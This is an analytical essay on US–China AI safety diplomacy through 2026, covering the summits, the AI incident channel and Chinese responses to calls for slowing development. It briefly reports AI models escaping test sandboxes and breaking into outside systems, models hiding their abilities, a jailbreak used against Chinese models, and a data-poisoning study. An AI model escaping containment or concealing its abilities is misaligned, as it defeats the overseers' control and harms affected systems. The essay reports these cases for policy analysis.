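American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese delegation also protested against American restrictions on technology. Drawing on experience as an American diplomat, Jay Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues.

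The Geneva round still led to an agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment on a catastrophic risk from AI that Xi has made with another leader, but its published wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. A military could let AI interpret radar signals or recommend a target and still comply. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford report, describes the commitment more broadly, as an agreement to limit the integration of AI into nuclear control systems.

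In the same year, the United States and China supported each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution was on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the Chinese one was on helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for about two years.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start an AI dialogue but described its purpose differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun named a benefit, not a danger, saying that the dialogue would help AI contribute to "the progress of human civilization" and to common welfare, as Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China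 AI Safety Dialogue* reports.

Other Chinese voices were more specific. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". The *People's Daily* listed AI safety beside climate change as a challenge that both countries face. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects these remarks along with essays by Chinese scholars, who agreed on the need for talks but gave different reasons for them:

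- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Xiao thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed joint exercises, technical exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about incidents.
- Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed rules. Sun considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The proposed agenda also included deepfakes and employment.
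- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control as subjects, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into American rules. Cai also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.
- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old foreign policy think tank, argued that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how fast the technology was moving.

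These essays are useful because the scholars discuss both the risks that official readouts omit and the political conditions that officials always attach. Cai, for instance, treats loss of control as a real subject for negotiation but still sees American-led safety rules as a threat. None of the essays states government policy.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

The first round of the new dialogue took place in September, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. A commerce ministry spokesman announced it on 24 September after listing agreements on tariffs and trade bodies, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade talks, led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American one. Neither specialises in AI, and the CAC, the regulator that tests Chinese models, did not lead. The arrangement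 puts AI safety in the same talks as the subjects on which Beijing wants concessions.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the summit produced eight "deliverables and understandings", the seventh of which is on AI. In the official text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agree to set up a China-US AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The text does not name any specific risks.

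The American version mentions a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese version uses "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it. China therefore did not agree to talks on superintelligence as the word is used in debates about extinction, where it means a machine far more capable than people. Trump also wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

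More detail appeared in Chinese than in the official communiqué. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been too short in September and that both sides planned to take up concrete questions in November. The account, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, saw three ways forward:

1. agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour by a model is a serious loss of control;
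2. decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not;
3. give China a full part in discussions of AI, and let more countries be heard.

Yuyuan Tantian treats models that escape as a practical problem that both governments need to be told about immediately. It also calls for penalties for a government that fails to report. These demands are much more precise than anything in the communiqué, and they appeared in Chinese on a domestic platform. The last item is the familiar claim to equal standing. The account also mentions the older harms of deepfakes and damage to social trust in the same passage.

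### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

Before the November talks, Bessent said that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". It remained unclear how the incident channel would work in practice. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

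Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China hosted the yearly summit of Pacific economies. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quoting Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. A day later, Bessent said on American television that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

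The published record of the meeting contains no Chinese confirmation of that agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's readout mentions human control but no limits on military systems. By itself, the readout repeats the WAIC formula and adds nothing about armies. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the agreement into a written statement. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement extends the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to major operations of every kind. Without a text, nobody can tell whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

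At the same summit, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI, so Xi seemed the more cautious of the two. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* draws the same contrast in its account of the meeting. Xi gained this advantage without accepting any new limits on Chinese companies.

Officials from both countries confirmed that the exchange would take place on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have published an account of the session by 4 December, so it is unclear whether it took place or whether the two sides discussed loss of control.

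China also agreed to talk about AI with two American allies that month. China and Australia decided to set up a dialogue on the safety, governance and uses of AI, United Daily News reports. China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement in favour of international governance of military AI, with a role for the UN. They also promised in the statement to continue talks on export controls, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes equipment for producing advanced chips, so the statement gave China an opening to discuss access to technology as well as military AI.

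### September 2026: the attack on slowdown proposals

In September 2026, several American AI executives called for slower development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress "should be slower", and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

Chinese state media responded within days but hardly discussed whether the executives were right about the danger. On 13 September the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the *People's Daily*, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. The next day China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, described the calls by Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to keep the United States dominant. It compared their plan to a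 club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. CNA reports that Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" the same day.

When Guo was asked about the American warnings again on 15 September, the emphasis changed. Guo said that AI was developing at an incredible speed and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep it from "getting out of control". ETV Bharat quotes the rest of the answer, which repeats China's usual diplomatic positions: no country or company can find effective solutions alone, the UN should have the main role, and China gives equal weight to development and security.

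On 14 September, Trump called the warnings a "global warming scam" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. When a Chinese spokesman asked for safeguards the next day, China could look responsible compared with Trump while still rejecting what American executives had proposed.

### How both positions can be sincere

A government can believe both that AI may escape control and that a particular slowdown would be unfair. The effect of a slowdown depends on its design. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind American ones. If everyone pauses for a year, the Chinese laboratories will still be six months behind. If everyone may instead develop AI up to a fixed level of capability, the Chinese laboratories will reach that level six months after the American ones and close the gap. Beijing's objection is strong against a pause, much weaker against a capability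 limit, and strongest against a plan that also keeps advanced chips from China.

The Global Times editorial argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. The argument is self-serving, but the editorial takes the risk for granted and disputes only who should manage it.

Beijing has also accepted delays when its own officials set the terms. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released many of them once the rules took effect that August. This suggests that Chinese officials are not opposed in principle to making AI companies wait. But the CAC was mainly worried about content then, so the episode isn't evidence that Beijing would delay a model for fear of catastrophe.

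Senior Chinese advisers defended a similar position at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, days after Amodei and Altman published essays on the need for caution. Gao Wen, the scientist who briefed Xi on AI in 2018, said that development matters most, but he also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, recommended following the example of civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan said that AI had already begun to improve itself. All three rejected a general slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

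The aviation comparison has a weakness. Regulators can let airlines grow because engineers know how to test a wing before anyone flies on it, but no comparable test exists for a model that hides its abilities. If Xue is right about self-improvement, safeguards have to keep pace with an accelerating process. The state media editorials don't address this problem. Present safeguards may be too weak even if Altman and Amodei want to protect their lead.

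### Is the safety talk mainly diplomatic?

There is a good case that China's talk of catastrophic AI risk is aimed at foreign audiences. Chinese leaders spoke of human control to those audiences first. The diplomatic language is too vague to commit China to anything, and it comes with requests for chips, influence and a central role for the UN, where China can count on the support of many developing countries. AI Safety in China reported that in spring 2025 China opened an AI dialogue with Britain and held a second meeting of its UN group on helping poorer countries with AI, while its new domestic standards left out frontier risks.

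State media also presented the 2026 talks in a way that suited China's interests. Asia Times reports that, before the Washington summit, state media attributed American interest in a dialogue to fear of losing the AI race. An official who expected a catastrophe would have little reason to treat a rival's wish to talk as a sign of weakness.

But Chinese officials and standards bodies describe catastrophic risk more concretely at home than abroad, which suggests that the concern is not mainly for foreigners. TC260 put its scenario of a power-seeking AI in a catalogue meant mainly for Chinese readers, and Wang Lihong spoke about escaped models at a domestic press conference. The Initiative, the Action Plan and the Washington communiqué, which address foreign audiences, contain nothing as concrete.

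China also has a self-interested reason to want the talks to succeed. Most of the strongest models are American, and several have entered outside systems without permission. Chinese regulators cannot inspect those models, so Beijing can learn of an escape only from American companies or the US government. An incident channel would help Beijing tell an accident from an attack, the problem Xiao Qian raised in May. On this evidence, diplomacy explains the wording and timing of China's statements on AI safety better than it explains the concern behind them.

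The channel would also oblige China to report its own accidents. Chinese companies say little about these in public, and Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about Kimi K3's sandbox escape. If Beijing used the channel to tell Washington that a Chinese model had escaped, it would give up some secrecy and prestige for safety, something none of its declarations has yet required it to do.

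## How outside analysts read the same record

Foreign analysts cannot observe how Beijing decides what to report to Washington, so they judge its intentions from published texts, tests of Chinese models and conversations with people close to the government. They reach conflicting conclusions, partly because they choose different evidence. Those who concentrate on TC260's frameworks find a growing fear of catastrophe, while those who concentrate on the binding standards mostly find political censorship.

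### Sheehan's judgement from 2024 to 2026

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (August 2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that Chinese views were changing quickly. He reasoned that eminent scientists had begun to warn of extreme risks, that such scientists advise the government, and that official texts had then adopted some of their language. This sequence is well documented, but it doesn't prove that the scientists caused the official change. The scientists also did not all agree. Gao Wen co-wrote a 2021 paper which said that an "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe, but at WAIC in 2024 he described general AI as a distant possibility.

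Sheehan acknowledged that the official evidence was mixed. China had reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration even if its leaders didn't share the concern, because signing protected its place in international talks. After the Third Plenum, an official explainer linked AI oversight to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models.

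Sheehan also said his case would be stronger if China required developers to test for certain risks or created a state institution like the British and American safety institutes. By that standard, the change two years later was real but incomplete. China had an association of existing institutions and a TC260 standards group led by Zhou Bowen, but no rule requiring a test for loss of control.

Sheehan's later statements are more cautious about what the leadership believes. In May 2026, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he said that safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind". People involved in the 2025 framework had told him they were thinking about the subject but did not yet know what they thought. His contacts also disagreed about whether officials saw Anthropic's Mythos as one more cyber problem or had been shaken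 by it.

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan also writes that fear of unemployment caused by AI has shot up over the past two years among ordinary people and, as far as outsiders can tell, among senior officials. The Party now also worries about the public's anxiety itself. Sheehan is the analyst most associated with a turn towards frontier safety, so his report that concern about jobs grew over the same period is strong evidence that frontier risks have been added to older concerns rather than replacing them.

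His position may influence his reading. He recommends technical exchanges between the two countries, which would be more useful if Chinese officials cared about the risks, and the people who talk to an American researcher are probably more internationally minded than most officials. But he also reports evidence that weakens the optimistic case. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks were nowhere near the American level, partly because the companies already put so much effort into complying with state rules.

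### The case for common ground

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draws a more hopeful conclusion from leaders' speeches, scientists' warnings and TC260's latest framework. One of its earliest quotations comes from Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zhang spoke three months before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, so a Chinese diplomat was discussing loss of control before the president did.

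MIRI collected only encouraging statements in its memo. It updated the memo on 13 October 2026, a month after Chen Yixin's essay and the foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering", but included neither. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. Such a halt could not work without China, so MIRI has a strong interest in finding evidence that China is willing to join.

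Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, made the narrower claim in September 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. In comments to the Guardian, reported by the Greek outlet Enikos, he pointed to TC260's third framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats and self-improving AI.

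Amodei and TC260 overlap more in the risks they describe than in the remedies they propose. Amodei wants an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with continuing access during training. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that TC260 asks developers to check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator a legal right of access. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, which gives them more power over developers than Amodei's American critics would allow, but they use it mainly for other purposes.

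Concordia AI knows the Chinese debate well and also depends on it. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco on international cooperation in October 2026. Concordia would lose its purpose as a go-between if either side decided that cooperation was hopeless, and because it is based in Beijing, it cannot criticise the Party as freely as a foreign consultancy can. The framework's text nevertheless supports Wagner's comparison.

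### The case that "safety" still means political control

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, rejects the idea that Chinese and Western views are converging. Its researcher Alex Colville bases this on the political content of the 2025 generative AI standards. Under the standards, companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body that drafted the standards also helped write a sample set of questions, whose answers treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power.

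Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had cited the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 as a sign of surprising agreement on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville's most telling evidence is the China Media Project's finding that 10 of the pledge's 17 signatories had also contributed to the standards. Firms that promised *anquan* to an international audience had therefore helped to write a domestic definition of it that puts political obedience first.

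This shows which concern has priority in the binding standards, but not that the other concerns are a pretence, since a company can test for both political content and dangerous abilities. The China Media Project gives less weight to the texts in which TC260 addresses loss of control most fully.

In late 2025 Colville replied to a *Nature* article that praised China's leadership in AI governance, and cited a test of Chinese models. The China Media Project used a simple trick, which OpenAI had long since blocked, to get models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to explain how to make weapons and illegal drugs. This took about five minutes, whereas some models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested withstood attack for up to seven hours. Colville concluded that people should judge Beijing's rhetoric against such unresolved failures.

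The comparison is uneven, because the British figure describes the most resistant models and the two teams used different methods. Weak safeguards may also reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of concern. American companies that often warn of catastrophe built the models that broke into outside systems in 2026, and few people would infer that their fears were insincere. But China's case differs in a way that supports Colville, because if the CAC can require politically approved answers about Taiwan before a chatbot launches, it could also require better protection against weapons-related requests.

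Company behaviour has improved since then. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks, and that DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Thorbecke presents these as a break with past practice, citing an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, only 3.6 per cent of which came with a safety report from the developer. The new disclosures address part of the China Media Project's criticism, although the companies seem to have made them voluntarily.

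Human rights groups share the project's view of what Chinese rules protect. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave the usual evasions about Xi but a detailed assessment of Donald Trump. Such tests are good evidence of censorship, but they don't show whether officials also fear AI escaping human control. Colville has since moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which receives money from Australia's defence department and is often critical of Beijing. In a newsletter there, he reported Zeng Yi's warning to Party cadres, an example of the change that the optimists describe.

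### Serious about risk, on China's terms

Kendra Schaefer of the advisory firm Trivium China said on the Trivium China Podcast after the Washington summit of September 2026 that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. This view explains why Chinese officials call for safeguards and denounce American calls for caution in the same week, a pattern that puzzles both optimists and sceptics.

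The timing of the official reaction supports Schaefer. Over June and July 2026, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond. Amodei's essay of 12 September also called for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on "distillation", the training of one model on another's output. Official condemnation followed within days. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) that the Party responded to the attack on China and said little about the proposal to slow development. Amodei's essay was also more prominent than the earlier statements, which may partly explain the different reaction.

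The Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that both American camps, those who want to slow AI down and those who refuse, want to contain China. This also suggests that Beijing's main objection is not to slowing down, because if it were, its newspapers should have welcomed the American politicians who refused to do so.

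Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technologists and policy advisers were sceptical but did not reject the plan outright. They doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable. Some influential advisers told Sheehan and Zhuang in private that they were interested in pacing as a response to frontier risks. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, but they are consistent with a January 2026 interview in the *People's Daily*, in which Zeng Yi called on countries to slow the race to superintelligence. Eight months after that interview, state media treated a similar proposal from an American company as a plot.

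Schaefer's reading leaves out how convenient it is for Beijing to present the danger as foreign. Colville, in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, describes how three state outlets covered a *Nature* study in which a small amount of harmful training data made models misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers had tested one model from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, but the Chinese articles implied that both were Western. A government that takes a risk seriously would want its public and developers to know that domestic models share the flaw.

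Schaefer also said that Chen Yixin's essay addressed some existential risks. That reading is generous, since Chen's six risks deal mainly with hostile forces, espionage and foreign monopoly. Trivium sells policy advice to companies and investors. Its clients need accurate forecasts of Chinese regulation, which is a reason to trust its work, but the firm also benefits when Chinese policy looks predictable.

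Other critics don't believe that China takes AI safety seriously. They expect Beijing to use talks as a pretext for complaining about export controls, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, and they point out that diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024.

### Disagreements about facts

Some of these disputes are about what Chinese officials and companies do. Two Asia Society analysts who attended the same conference in July 2026 gave nearly opposite accounts in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" meant security and control of information. He found that developers treated it as compliance and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo found a "major evolution" in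 thinking and called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking.

Graylin and Triolo had talked to different people. Graylin emphasises regulators and commercial laboratories, while Triolo emphasises the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Tsinghua University and Zeng's institute. Both accounts can be accurate if concern has spread through the research institutions faster than through the companies. Graylin predicted that proposals about loss of control would win little support from Beijing. That now looks too pessimistic, because within about two months both governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, and a Chinese state media account called for it to cover serious losses of control.

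Analysts also disagree about how soon Chinese developers expect superhuman AI. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that a shortage of computing power makes Chinese companies and officials think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. In an interview with Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says he believes the companies are more ambitious than most observers realise, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both name general AI as their goal. Chorzempa says they expect to reuse American work on alignment and security. If so, their limited safety research reflects a decision to rely on that work and doesn't show that they consider the risk imaginary. TC260's 2026 statement that AI had already begun to speed up its own development is also hard to reconcile with Chan's account of official thinking.

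### Disagreements about *anquan* and about proof

Some disputes are about the meaning of words, so more facts would not settle them. In the Asia Society collection, Kristy Loke says Xi divided AI risks into "internal" and "external" ones, which would match the Western categories of misaligned models and human misuse. Loke's comparison partly fits Xi's "inherent" risks but not the "secondary" ones, which are knock-on effects rather than misuse.

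Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control". Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank devoted to technological competition, and relies heavily on Chen's essay. On her reading, Americans debate safety versus speed, whereas Chinese officials weigh the Party's control against the speed of adoption. The security ministry and the CAC favour control, the planning and industry ministries favour speed, and the researchers who worry about frontier risks have far less power than either group.

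Thorbecke draws the opposite conclusion from the same obsession with control, arguing that a Party that will not tolerate rivals has little reason to tolerate machines that nobody controls. This argument is persuasive for an AI that threatens the Party's rule, but less so for risks that build up slowly and leave its authority intact. The China Media Project counts political control as a catastrophic risk in its own right, because AI could help authoritarian governments shape what everyone believes. By that definition, stricter Chinese content rules make the world less safe, while an analyst who defines catastrophe as an AI takeover will consider those rules irrelevant.

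A third dispute is over what would prove sincerity, as Zeng's interview in the *People's Daily* illustrates. MIRI cites Zeng's warnings as promising signals. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, notes that Zeng recommended Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as the way to slow the race, and sees this as alignment with the Party's diplomatic strategy. Both can be right, because a scientist who fears extinction and wants to be published in the Party's newspaper has good reason to recommend the Party's programme.

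In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan argues that detailed talks soon reveal, without any need for trust, whether officials have thought hard about a risk and how to reduce it. Such knowledge would be much harder to fake than a slogan. But Sheehan concedes that officials who understand a danger may still do nothing about it.

### What could have caused the change

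Analysts have proposed several causes, which lead to different expectations about when official language should change and how.

| Proposed cause | Expected timing | Expected wording |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Soon after a technical advance | Names the new ability, such as hacking |
| Incidents | Within weeks of an accident | Refers to real cases |
| Expert advocacy | Months or years after scientists' warnings | Repeats the scientists' terms |
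| Rivalry with the United States | Around summits and new sanctions | Combines danger with complaints about access and hegemony |
| Imitation | After a foreign text appears | Borrows foreign categories and phrases |
| Confidence in China's position | Stricter when leaders feel strong, looser when they feel behind | Moves between control and growth |

More capable models explain much of the timing in 2026. Chan traces the new concern about cyberattacks to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, and to an American firm's experimental tool that could quickly compromise accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging service. Chen named Mythos in his essay five months later. But more capable models cannot explain why TC260 described a self-aware, power-seeking AI in 2024, when nobody had built anything like it.

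The explanation that AI incidents prompted official statements about AI risk fits the autumn of 2026 best. Wang Lihong and TC260 both referred to models that had escaped from tests, and Chan notes that state media widely covered the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Xi's speech is harder to explain this way, because Hugging Face apparently disclosed the attack only after the speech. The coverage of the *Nature* study also suggests that a failure gets more attention in China when the model is American.

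Expert advocacy and imitation are the better explanations for the 2024 wording, but they are hard to separate. In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines that included self-replication and power-seeking, six months before TC260's first framework named both. However, TC260 had already mentioned self-replication that February, so the scientists and the drafters may both have taken the idea from international research. Foreign ideas reach China quickly. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) describes how an influential Chinese technology account published an earnest summary of an Amodei essay the day after it appeared.

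China also has a commercial motive for borrowing. According to an expert commentary quoted by the China Media Project, the 2025 framework would win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad. But if the framework were only an imitation, it would probably be a closer copy and leave out Chinese concerns such as foreign supply cut-offs.

Rivalry with the United States can make Beijing either more or less willing to discuss AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first refused to discuss it, partly out of anger at export controls, and agreed once it saw little downside to talking. Because rivalry can explain both the refusal and the agreement, it does little to predict Beijing's position unless analysts also identify what changed Beijing's calculation.

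In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain the shift as part of a cycle in which policy follows China's view of its own technological and economic strength, the last explanation in the table. Two events fit this account. AI entered the national emergency plan in early 2025, a month after DeepSeek's success raised Chinese confidence, and Xi gave his speech a day after the launch of Kimi K3. But TC260 also expanded its catalogue of extreme risks in 2024, when China saw itself as behind. The cycle may therefore explain binding rules, which cost companies money, better than it explains frameworks.

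Two forecasts made in May 2026 could help separate these causes. Sheehan expects China to handle AI as it handled the internet, first securing political control, then promoting economic use, and only later dealing with wider social effects. The next rules would then cover jobs and dependence as well as security. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing largely left internet companies alone as long as they censored properly, then cracked down on the whole sector, and expects AI companies to face something similar.

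A serious accident with a Chinese model would be the best test of whether incidents drive policy. If they do, Beijing would probably respond with new limits on domestic development. Schaefer thinks such an accident could end Beijing's support for open-weight releases, but expects officials to withhold information about what happened, as they did with COVID-19.
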